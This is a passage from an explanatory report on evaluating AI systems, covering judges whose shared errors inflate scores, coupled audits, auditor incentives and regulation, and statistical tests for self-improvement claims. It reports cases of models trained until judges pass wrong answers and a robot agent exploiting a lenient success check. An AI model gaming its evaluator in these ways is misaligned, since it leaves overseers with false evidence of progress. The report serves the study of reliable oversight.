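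The panel of three is a useful test of whether judges' errors are independent. If they had been, the panel would have passed 47 per cent of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). It passed 55 per cent, so shared errors added eight percentage points. Most of the panel's failure came from the poor quality of the individual judges. Shared errors mattered more on programming tasks, where all three judges on a similar panel passed 16 per cent of the faulty programs, 2.4 times as many as if their errors had been independent.

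Training the model to satisfy the whole panel raised the panel's false-pass rate from 41 to 73 per cent. The share of wrong answers passed by a fourth judge, which was not used in the training, also rose, from 56 to 85 per cent. Adding more judges to training may only teach a developer's system to convince more judges.

An unrelated judge may still be worth using for ordinary work. Zhou cites 2025 research by Lu and colleagues, who found that models check the work of other model families more reliably than their own. But that advantage can shrink once a developer has selected or trained a system to score well with a judge.

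The 74-point gap between the judge and the hidden key is an extreme case. The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, and Zhou kept that share high by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it got about 84 per cent of the problems right, and the gap after training was only about nine points. Zhou also repeated the main experiment with a Gemma model, and the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs. The study shows that a judge's score can rise a long way with no real improvement, but all of its models were small, and it doesn't show how often this happens when large models are trained.

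The effect can also occur without training. In another test, a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and its own judge picked one. The judge overstated the pass rate by 20 points when it had one program to choose from and by 59 points when it had 16, because the larger set was more likely to include a faulty program that the judge rated highly.

Zhou found a remedy for the mathematics problems. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the one it was given, its false-pass rate was about 1 per cent. Only telling it to recompute the answer had left the rate at 72 per cent. A judge that commits to its own answer first will pass a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake.

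However, the judge could solve 93 per cent of these problems when free to reason, so it was far better than the restricted model whose answers it was grading. On the programming tasks, committing first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare exactly. Two correct repairs to the same fault can look completely different, so the method would not work for Mender without another way to compare them.

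### When an audit shares the judge's bias

A developer might use one judge to choose between versions and another to audit the final result. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues worked out how far such an audit can go wrong when the two graders have a bias in common. They call it a coupled audit. Their result is:

audited gain − true gain = λ × (bias at the end − bias at the start)

Here λ (lambda) is the share of the first judge's bias that the auditor also has. It is 0 if the auditor's errors are unrelated to that bias and 1 if the auditor has all of it. The result assumes that the judge and the auditor score on the same scale and that the auditor's remaining errors average to zero.

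Suppose Mender's judge likes long explanations. This adds two points to Mender 4's score and ten to Mender 5's, so the bias grows by eight points. The true improvement is three points, and the judge reports eleven (3 + 8). An auditor's result then depends on λ:

- with λ = 0, the audit finds the true gain of 3 points;
- with λ = 0.5, it finds 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7 points;
- with λ = 1, it finds all 11 points.

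Growth in the judge's bias matters more than its size. If a bias toward long explanations added ten points to both versions' scores, even an auditor with λ = 1 would measure the gain correctly. But a developer that keeps the changes its judge scores highly will tend to make the bias grow. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that if the developer also revises the judge using outputs the judge selected, the judge's blind spots may get worse with each round.

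New test tasks don't solve this problem. They remove the advantage a system gets when its developer used the same tasks to select it, but an auditor who likes long explanations will like them on new tasks too. Larger samples don't help either, since they make the audit more precise without changing λ.

Knowing which models serve as judge and auditor isn't enough to determine λ, the auditor's bias as a fraction of the judge's. Models from different companies may share a bias, and the same model may show less of it with different instructions. To estimate λ, the company needs a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as software tests or a panel of experts. If the company measures a gain of three points with the reference, eleven with the judge and seven with the auditor, λ is (7 − 3) / (11 − 3), or 0.5. The estimate's accuracy depends on the reference, and it applies only to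 this bias and these versions of the judge and auditor.

Chen and colleagues describe two real cases of dependence between graders. In the first, a self-improving system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine developed a program that writes mathematical proofs, which were scored by a panel that included the system's own grader. The program beat a human-designed one when that grader was on the panel, but scored slightly lower without it (4.03 against 4.08). In the second, one of the two outside judges of a system called MASS was a model that had also written the system's practice tasks. The judges' scores showed gains, but two benchmarks with executable tests showed none.

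Neither case measures λ, and in the second, the judges and the software tests may have measured different abilities. But both show that a developer can easily publish its results with and without any judge that helped build the system, so that readers can see how much the claim depends on that judge.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Each of these methods needs some reliable labels, though an AI judge may reduce the number. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no better than the system it grades, even an unlimited supply of AI verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed, for example from 400 to 200.

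The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- every verdict is pass or fail;
- the evaluator draws the human-labelled cases at random;
- the method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would be right on average over many samples;
- the judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right.

The proof uses the correlation ρ (rho) between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The best possible method multiplies the value of the human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). Under the last assumption, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the multiplier can't exceed 2.

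Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, and two judges each agree with the truth 90 per cent of the time. The first judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects one right answer in nine. Its ρ² is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with its verdicts are as informative as up to 180 labels alone. The second judge passes every answer, so its verdicts contain no information and save no labels.

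To estimate Mender 5's success rate of about 68 per cent to within five points, the company would need about 334 randomly chosen labels. With an AI judge that is no better at recognising a good repair than Mender is at producing one, the company would still need at least 167. That saving is worthwhile, but experts would still have to do at least half the labelling.

In practice the savings are often smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU and on a benchmark of chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when the best models of 2024 judged a far weaker one. The theorem depends on how the judge compares with the system it judges, so it applies equally to newer models if both have improved.

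There are ways around the limit. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum multiplier rises from 2 to 4. This can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when sound tests can check a program. The theorem doesn't cover biased methods, but an evaluator who uses one has to show that its bias is small, which also takes labels. Choosing cases strategically instead of at random may further reduce the number of labels needed, though in the paper's experiments it rarely beat the factor of two for the strongest systems.

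The limit is most restrictive for the newest systems, because a developer may have no judge better than the system it has just built. The theorem also covers human graders who know less than the system. If Mender 5 repairs programs better than the people who check its work, hiring more of those people will only slightly reduce the number of expert labels the company needs.

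## Who should check the evaluator

The company that sells Mender can test its AI judge by the methods above, but its customers would then have to trust the company's account of its own judge. If the company hires an outside firm to test it, customers have to trust that firm. A third party could check the firm, but then someone would have to check the third party. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who will guard the guards, and people now ask the same about AI evaluators.

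### The regress argument

The worry rests on three premises:

1. A verdict deserves trust only if somebody has checked the evaluator that produced it.
2. Whoever checks an evaluator is also an evaluator.
3. No evaluator can vouch for itself.

People have good reason to trust a kitchen scale, even though nobody can finish an endless series of checks on it. The premises seem to require such a series before any verdict deserves trust, so at least one of them must be weaker than it looks.

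In the first premise, trust is all or nothing. Suppose one in ten of the judge's verdicts is wrong, each wrong verdict costs the company $5,000, and a reviewer who charges $60 a case catches nine errors in ten. The first review of a case saves $450 on average (0.1 × 0.9 × $5,000). That leaves one verdict in a hundred wrong. An equally good second reviewer would save only $45, which is less than the fee, so the company should stop after one review. If a wrong verdict cost $1 million, four reviews would be worth paying for and a fifth would not. Checking ends because each review saves less than the one before, and eventually less than its fee. These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent.

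The second premise is true, but the checker may have a much easier job than the evaluator. In mathematics, for example, finding a proof can take years. Once somebody has written it out in full for a proof assistant such as Lean, a small part of that software, called the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Even if the rest of the software has many bugs, or the person or AI that found the proof made many mistakes, an incorrect proof still has to pass the kernel's check. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, is only a few hundred lines of code, so a specialist can read all of it, and other programmers can write a second kernel and compare the results.

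However, a kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. If Mender's engineers ask for a proof that a repaired program always returns a list in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Somebody still has to judge whether the statement matches what the engineers meant. Nobody has a formal statement of a claim such as "safe to release".

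The third premise is mostly right, since a judge that passes its own wrong answers will usually pass them again. An evaluator can still provide evidence against itself, for example by giving opposite verdicts on the same repair. But the premise leaves another way out, because it allows evaluators to check one another in a circle.

### Circles, bribes and rewards

In his 2007 Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz proposed that guards monitor one another in a circle, so that none goes unchecked. B monitors A, C monitors how well B does it, and A monitors C. For Mender, a laboratory could grade the agent, an auditor could re-grade some of the laboratory's verdicts, and the company could review the auditor.

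When evaluators check one another in a circle, each has some power over whoever checks them. The company could threaten the auditor with a bad review unless the auditor goes easy on a laboratory that is lenient with the company. Even without threats, evaluators who share a blind spot will approve one another in good faith.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, examines how corruption affects a chain of guardians. He assumes that they have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours can make a deal to avoid a punishment. He finds that monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. This is a worst case, since real evaluators usually have scruples and reputations. It still suggests making it hard for neighbours to strike deals, for example by choosing each checker at random and at short notice.

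Another answer is to pay the monitor so that honest work is worthwhile. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) illustrates the problem with characters from *Robinson Crusoe*. An owner hires Friday to work and Robinson to watch him, but can't see either of them. Watching takes effort, so if Friday always works, Robinson can stay at home, report that Friday worked, and be right every time. Once Friday realises this, he has no reason to work.

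Rahman's contract solves the problem by having Friday shirk now and then on purpose:

1. The owner secretly tells Friday to work on most days and to shirk on a few days chosen at random.
2. Robinson doesn't know what the owner told Friday, and reports what Friday did.
3. The owner pays Robinson according to whether his report matches the secret instruction.
4. When the instruction was to work, the owner pays Friday only if Robinson reports that he worked.

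Robinson now has to watch, because a guess will sometimes cost him money. Friday has to work when the owner tells him to, because Robinson is watching. Nobody needs to watch Robinson, since the owner already knows what his report should be. The drawback is a few days of deliberate idleness. The owner can make these days as rare as he likes, but only by raising the stakes for Robinson. Economists call this approach virtual enforcement.

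The same calculation applies to Mender's reviewers. Suppose a careful review takes $30 worth of effort and catches every planted fault, and the company plants a fault in one repair in 50. A reviewer who approves everything saves $30 per repair, so the penalty for missing a planted fault has to exceed $1,500 ($30 × 50). If the company plants a fault in only one repair in 500, the penalty has to exceed $15,000, which few reviewers could pay. The contract also needs a penalty for rejecting sound repairs.

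The scheme fails if whoever plants the faults tells the reviewers where they are. It also assumes that the owner wants the truth. A developer that doesn't want to know about its agent's faults can plant only easy ones, pay its reviewers for finding them all, and publish the high detection rate. For AI, the owner's role should go to someone who would be harmed if a false verdict were accepted, such as a customer or a public authority.

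### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence that such arrangements can work, though it concerns factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a new audit system, run with the pollution control board of the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly report from a certified auditor since 1996. The rules looked strict. Every audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

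But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Evidently many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a different system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
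- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. For airborne dust, auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

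Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't have come only from attracting more honest firms. The contract could also change how truthfully the same firm reported.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, although the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the board's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

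Since the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat readings. If auditors were assigned at random but nobody repeated their readings, they could collect the fee without doing the work or take a bribe.

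Duflo and colleagues compare their repeat readings with Rahman's contract, in which the owner has to change something secretly to find out whether the monitor notices. Pollution varies by itself, so a second reading can test the monitor without a secret change. One extra layer of checking was enough to make a large difference. Nobody checked the colleges that took the second readings, because they never audited plants of this type for a living and had nothing to gain from a false reading.

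### From smokestacks to AI models

The conflict of interest is the same in both fields. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies and could go to another agency if one refused them the top rating. AI developers also choose their outside evaluators, even when they pay them nothing. The Gujarat results are a good reason to let somebody else choose.

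In one way, repeat checks should be easier for AI. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but a saved copy of Mender 5 will be the same next month. A second team can give it the same tasks, as long as the developer keeps the copy and gives the team access.

AI evaluation has no equivalent yet for other parts of the Gujarat system. The colleges had standard instruments, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. Two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive, and neither has an instrument to settle it. Paying one evaluator for agreeing with another would be risky, because the first could earn more by predicting the other's opinion than by investigating the model. Paying for accuracy makes most sense when somebody can check the verdict against a known answer.

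Random assignment also needs a pool of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. The pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Finally, Gujarat's board had power over the plants, and in the year before the experiment it cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them at least once.

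### The candidates

The developer should check its evaluators, because it knows its system best and can check them every day, long before an outsider arrives. The objection is that it gains from lenient evaluators and decides what happens to the results. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates developing an evaluation from conducting it, which could reduce the problem. A developer could run a test every night that somebody else had written, and an outsider could repeat a sample of the runs. The paper also discusses development by governments, government contractors and third parties with grants.

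Rival evaluators have the skill to find each other's mistakes and may win work by doing so, for example by showing that a competitor's judge passes faulty repairs. But rivals who depend on the same few developers for access may agree with each other to avoid seeming difficult. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology about an ideological "monoculture" in which many evaluators share friends, colleagues and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. Reviewers from medicine or accounting might find mistakes that three AI laboratories would all miss.

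A professional or accrediting body would help buyers who can't judge an evaluator. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says that clients can't tell who is legitimate, and names accreditation as the first thing he would build. An accreditor can also require evaluators to refuse work when they have a conflict of interest. The main objection is that a certificate proves what somebody knows, but is weaker evidence of what they will report when a client is paying. Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they were certified. Accreditation would also be shallow at present, because the field has few validated methods on which to test evaluators.

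Unlike private bodies, a public regulator can compel a developer to open its records and punish it for refusing. It can also represent people who never bought the product. But governments struggle to pay the salaries that AI specialists command, and a new administration can quickly change a regulator's priorities. Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to shield the body that oversees evaluators from politics, spending limits and pay caps. They and others point to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a US non-profit that inspects the work of company auditors under the supervision of a federal agency.

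Insurers lose their own money when they trust a bad evaluation. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV inspection organisations, which now test cars and medical devices. AI may be harder to insure than boilers, which exploded one at a time and often enough for insurers to learn the odds. A fault in a widely used AI model could hurt thousands of policyholders at once, and the worst accidents could be too large for any insurer to cover.

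Courts can make a careless evaluator pay and can force people to produce documents, but they act only after someone has been harmed. It is also still unclear how they would divide responsibility among the developer, the business using the system and the evaluator. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would weaken this check by protecting licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection may encourage more people to become evaluators, but careless ones would face little legal risk.

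The last candidate is anyone willing to repeat the work. Open replication doesn't require appointing a checker, and a developer can't put pressure on everyone. It works well for public benchmarks, where outsiders can run the tests and find the broken ones, but badly for secret material. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. Publishing test tasks also lets developers train on them. And nobody may volunteer, since replication is slow and earns little credit.

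None of the candidates is good enough alone, but their weaknesses differ. The most useful reform would probably be to let a public authority, or a fund it supervises, choose and pay the evaluators of high-risk systems and arrange secret re-checks. The Gujarat experiment tested these features. Evaluators could then qualify for the pool through accreditation, and anyone could replicate what they publish.

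### Rules and proposals

Existing rules fall far short of this. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum (an association of evaluation organisations), sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations, but it applies only where the parties agree to follow it.

California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets a state agency designate "independent verification organisations", expert bodies that assess whether AI systems meet set requirements. Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use these organisations. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The public will be able to see who the auditors are, but registration doesn't show that they are competent.

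Illinois took the opposite approach to California, which will approve evaluators but not require developers to hire them. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but according to the summary by Kalkar and colleagues, the law names no authority to decide which auditors qualify. An Illinois developer could choose a California-designated body, which would help, but the developer would still be choosing its own auditor.

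Connecticut is piloting a voluntary scheme with up to five approved organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce.

The most detailed proposals come from researchers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues suggested grading audits on four assurance levels, by how little the auditor takes on trust. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and says the top two aren't feasible yet. Auditors would have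 to disclose financial ties, use standard terms of engagement, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could withdraw their accreditation. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of the people this body would supervise helped propose it.

Kalkar and colleagues, writing in November 2026, focus more on who pays. They want a law that makes companies contribute to a common fund. The fund's administrator would choose an evaluator for each job and pay for each completed stage of work, whatever the result. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick its own. They argue that voluntary funding is weaker, citing Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The board's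 trust is legally separate from Meta but depends on Meta for further money.

Koivula and Tlaie would start with a voluntary fund launched by the Frontier Model Forum. They suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an amount they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. The fund would be quick to set up, but the forum belongs to the developers, and a company that disliked the findings could stop paying.

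Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, evaluators would write down their questions, methods and data needs before testing. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access, and "insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding records. A separate oversight body would approve each evaluator only for particular kinds of work and re-examine some of its evaluations, including a random selection. If a conclusion lacked support, the evaluator would redo the analysis at its own expense. Evaluators couldn't sell advice to companies they assess. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding test cases in evaluators' ordinary work, which is similar to Rahman's idea.

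| Rule or proposal | What evaluators must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Meet minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency | Nobody by law, since it is voluntary |
| California SB 813 | Show expertise, independence and documented methods to gain designation | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Register by 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois SB 315 | Be competent and financially independent of frontier developers | No designating authority named |
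| Brundage and colleagues | Disclose ties, use standard terms, observe cooling-off periods | A proposed "auditor of auditors" |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Register a plan, stay within approved kinds of work, accept random re-examination | A proposed oversight body, with a separate fund administrator |

The plan by Kalkar and colleagues is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, and for that reason the most promising. It is also by far the most elaborate. It needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, certifiers, validation institutions, an arbitrator and expert panels, many of which, they admit, don't exist. A leading developer releases a new model about every two months, so an evaluation that has to wait for a bid, a plan and an arbitrator could easily finish too late. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome. Two of them work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company,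 and they argue for extending independent evaluation from frontier developers to businesses that use AI, which would create a much larger market. Their argument for this extension is still sound, because a model that is harmless when it drafts emails can be harmful when it screens job applicants.

### Evaluation without consequences

Some campaigners think none of this addresses the main problem, which is that a developer can release a model even after an evaluator proves it dangerous. They argue that testing then gives the developer good publicity and leaves the public to prove danger, when the developer should have to prove safety. They also say it takes money and talent away from the campaign for binding laws.

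The usual reply is that lawmakers can't easily require a test that nobody knows how to run, and that evaluators working under voluntary agreements are now developing the methods and training the people a law would need. The Illinois law gives this reply some support because it makes outside audits compulsory. But requiring an audit is much weaker than requiring action on its findings. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most harmful systems would fall far below that threshold.

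Before the experiment in Gujarat, the pollution board didn't believe the audits and made little use of them, so its power to impose severe penalties did little good. When the reports became more honest, the plants that cleaned up most were those with the most to fear from the board, so honest reports would probably have achieved much less without the penalties. On this evidence, the campaigners are right to demand consequences but wrong to treat better evaluation as a distraction.

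Some consequences don't need a new law. A bank that buys Mender can choose its own evaluator and write into the contract that Mender loses access to payment software if the evaluator finds a single deleted record. That would give the company a strong reason to fix the fault, but it wouldn't help customers too small to negotiate such terms.

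## How to show that successive versions are improving

Suppose an evaluator that outsiders trust has now graded every version from Mender 1 to Mender 5. Mender also now proposes changes to its own instructions and tools, and the company keeps the ones that raise Mender's score. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement if the changes a system keeps also make it better at finding further improvements. The company would like to announce that Mender is improving itself, but that could mean several things.

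### Five claims about a lineage

Chen and colleagues separate five claims that people make about self-improving systems. Each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The last version is better | Mender 5 beats Mender 1 on held-out tasks, under equal conditions | A higher score on the tasks that guided the changes |
| Gains accumulate | Scores for each version in turn on the same held-out tasks | A held-out test of the last version only |
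| The process repeats | Two or more complete reruns from Mender 1, each with a held-out test | Many tests of the same Mender 5 |
| The method of improvement has itself improved | The old and new methods, applied to copies of one version at equal cost | A better final version |
| Those improvements compound | Several such comparisons, in which the newer method's advantage keeps growing | A few rounds of accelerating scores |

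All of this evidence also needs a grader that doesn't share the biases of the judge that chose the changes.

A company can have a better product, steady gains and a process that works every time without ever changing its method, so only the claims about the method itself are specific to recursive improvement. A system can satisfy a claim lower in the table without satisfying those above it. If successive versions scored 61, 70, 58, 66 and 75 per cent in every rerun, the process would reliably produce a better final version, but the gains would not be steady. A later method can also be better than an earlier one even if the versions it produced happened to get worse.

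A real gain may also have nothing to do with the loop of proposals and tests. The company might have achieved the same gain by having Mender 1 attempt each repair many times and picking the best attempt, using the same amount of computing. To show that the loop produced the gain, the company would have to compare the two methods with equal amounts of computing.

### Why a rising score can mean nothing

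Suppose Mender proposes 99 changes, none of which makes any difference. The company scores each changed version and keeps it if it beats the current best. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens on these assumptions:

- every proposal is exactly as good as the original;
- each score contains a random error, unrelated to the other errors and drawn from the same distribution;
- the company accepts any score higher than the current version's, however small the difference.

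The first proposal has an even chance of beating the original. The second is accepted only if it has the luckiest score of the three versions so far, which has a probability of one in three. For the last proposal, the probability is one in a hundred. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore:

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

If the errors also follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value on average. A score based on Mender's 600 trials is typically off by about two points, so the company would report four successful upgrades and a gain of about five points, entirely due to chance. With 1,000 proposals, it would accept about 6.5 of them. A new test of the final version would show no gain on average, provided the new test's errors average zero for whichever version the company selected.

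Real loops don't fit these assumptions exactly. When two versions attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises both scores, and that part of the error cancels out. If all the errors were identical, the company would accept no new versions. Requiring a minimum margin would also reduce false upgrades. The figure of 4.2 is therefore useful only as a reference point.

There is good evidence that lucky scores matter in practice, though. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, whose researchers retested 23 of their best candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores. Another system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, raised its accuracy by 42.4 points on the tasks that guided its search, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of task, so luck probably explains only part of the gap.

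Counting accepted changes can be even more misleading. In a robotics project that ran for 123 rounds, every accepted change had passed replays, trials on new scenes and a held-out task, but the robot never completed the job it was meant to learn. Its evaluator counted a reach as successful if it ended anywhere within a sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Better statistics would not have solved this, because the evaluator was measuring the wrong thing.

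### A promotion rule that limits false gains

New test tasks for every proposal would remove much of the problem, but they are expensive. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a rule called REUSE that lets a developer use one set of tasks throughout. It deals with three sources of false promotion:

- the best of several candidates in a round tends to have had a lucky score;
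- the more rounds a developer runs, the more chances there are for a mistake;
- later candidates can adapt to the test tasks through the results of earlier rounds.

Ordinary statistical corrections account for many candidates and many rounds, but not for adaptation, because they assume that nobody used the test results to design the candidates.

REUSE works like this:

1. Before the search begins, the developer draws a random set of test tasks and hides it from whatever proposes the changes.
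2. In each round, the proposer offers up to K candidates, and the developer runs each one on all the tasks.
3. For each candidate, the developer counts only the tasks on which either the candidate or the current version succeeds and the other fails. If the two are equally good, each should win about half of these.
4. A candidate passes if it wins so many that luck is a very unlikely explanation. If several pass, the developer promotes the one with the largest average gain.
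5. The proposer learns which candidate won, if any. It never sees scores or results on individual tasks.

The last step limits how much the proposer can find out about the test. It can still adapt to the sequence of decisions, so REUSE allows for every sequence that could have occurred. With eight candidates a round, there are about 80 million ways to have made three promotions in the first 99 rounds. The developer chooses a total probability of error, α, and the rule divides it among all the possible comparisons. In round t, after p promotions, each comparison gets:

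**δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]**

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in a promotion. The factor K^(p + 1) covers the candidates that could have won those rounds and the K candidates in the current round. The remaining terms divide the error budget between rounds and numbers of promotions, so the total never exceeds α. Part of each δ goes to the test, and the rest to a cautious estimate of the size of the improvement. Adding these estimates gives a lower bound on the total gain.

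With α at 5 per cent and eight candidates a round, δ is about 0.16 per cent in the first round. By round 100, after three promotions, it is less than one in a quadrillion. This sounds hopeless, but the size of improvement that REUSE can reliably detect grows much more slowly. It is roughly:

√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of tasks and d is the share on which the two versions get different results. With 2,000 tasks and different results on a tenth of them, the smallest detectable improvement rises from 2.7 points in the first round to 6.0 points in round 100.

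Mender's 200 tasks would be far too few to reliably detect the seven-point improvement that the company reported. If the company had tested one candidate for each release, Mender 5 would be the fourth candidate, after three promotions. Assuming that Mender 4 and Mender 5 get different results on a fifth of the tasks, REUSE could reliably detect only an improvement of about 14 points or more. It would need about 800 tasks to detect seven points.

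Sun and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the search is a real improvement. The proof requires that the test tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, that they played no part in development, and that the proposer receives only the promotion decisions. The guarantee no longer holds if a Mender engineer reads one failed test and uses it to suggest the next change. It also doesn't cover an evaluator that consistently rewards the wrong thing.

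Sun and colleagues also tested the rule. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed changes to a program that predicts the type of forest growing on a piece of land. Each search lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, and the researchers ran 30 searches with 2,000 test examples and 30 with 10,000. They used another 50,000 examples to estimate whether each promotion was real. None of the promotions under REUSE were false, compared with 20.7 per cent under the worst of the other promotion rules they tried.

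However, the final program under REUSE scored within 0.04 percentage points of those from the best alternatives, so false promotions evidently did little lasting harm in this experiment. REUSE would not have helped a developer who only wanted a good final program, but a developer who wanted to say that every release was an improvement would have needed something like it. The experiment also used a task that was cheap to run and had thousands of examples. Developers who test agents on jobs that take hours will seldom have so many.

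### Separating a better method from an easier start

Suppose Mender 2's method of improving itself produced a gain of one point and Mender 4's produced a gain of eight. This difference doesn't by itself show that the later method is better, because that method started from a different version of Mender, which may have been easier to improve.

Chen and colleagues give a simple example. A system can be in state A or state B, and it scores zero in both. Any method of improvement adds 0.1 to its score from state A and 0.8 from state B. The developer happens to use the earlier method in state A and the later one in state B:

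| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 0.1 (observed) | 0.8 (never tried) |
| Later method | 0.1 (never tried) | 0.8 (observed) |

The observed gains differ by 0.7, although the methods are equally good. Comparing systems with equal scores doesn't help, because both states score zero. The same problem can also hide a real advance, since a system's gains may shrink near the highest possible score even as its method gets better.

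More records of the same kind can't settle the matter either. If a system's state completely determines its method of improvement, the developer will see each state with only one method. Chen and colleagues prove that such records are always compatible with the method having no effect. Sometimes chance or differences in history produce two methods in the same state, and then ordinary records contain some information about which is better.

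A swap test shows whether a later method of improving a system works better than an earlier one. The developer makes two identical copies of one version, applies the earlier method to one and the later method to the other, gives both the same budget, and tests the results on held-out tasks. In a test of this kind, MetaRSI, a system that revises its own method of improvement, gained 4.9 points with its original method and 7.2 with its revised one.

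Other swap tests have had less encouraging results. In one, an agent discovered by a system called AIDE² and an agent designed by people each tried three times to improve the same starting system. Their final scores averaged 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. A system called STOP found a method that helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A swap test therefore supports a claim about the starting systems it used. To claim that a method is better in general, the developer has to try it on a range of starting systems.

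The copies must be identical except for the method. In a test of another system, SwarmRSI, the notes the system had inherited from earlier work contained parts of solutions it could use on the new tasks, so any advantage could have come from them.

Many researchers compare a complete run in which the method can change with one in which it stays fixed. The comparison shows whether letting the method change was worthwhile overall. But the two runs soon reach different states, so it doesn't show whether the later method would beat the earlier one from the same starting point.

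### What published studies report

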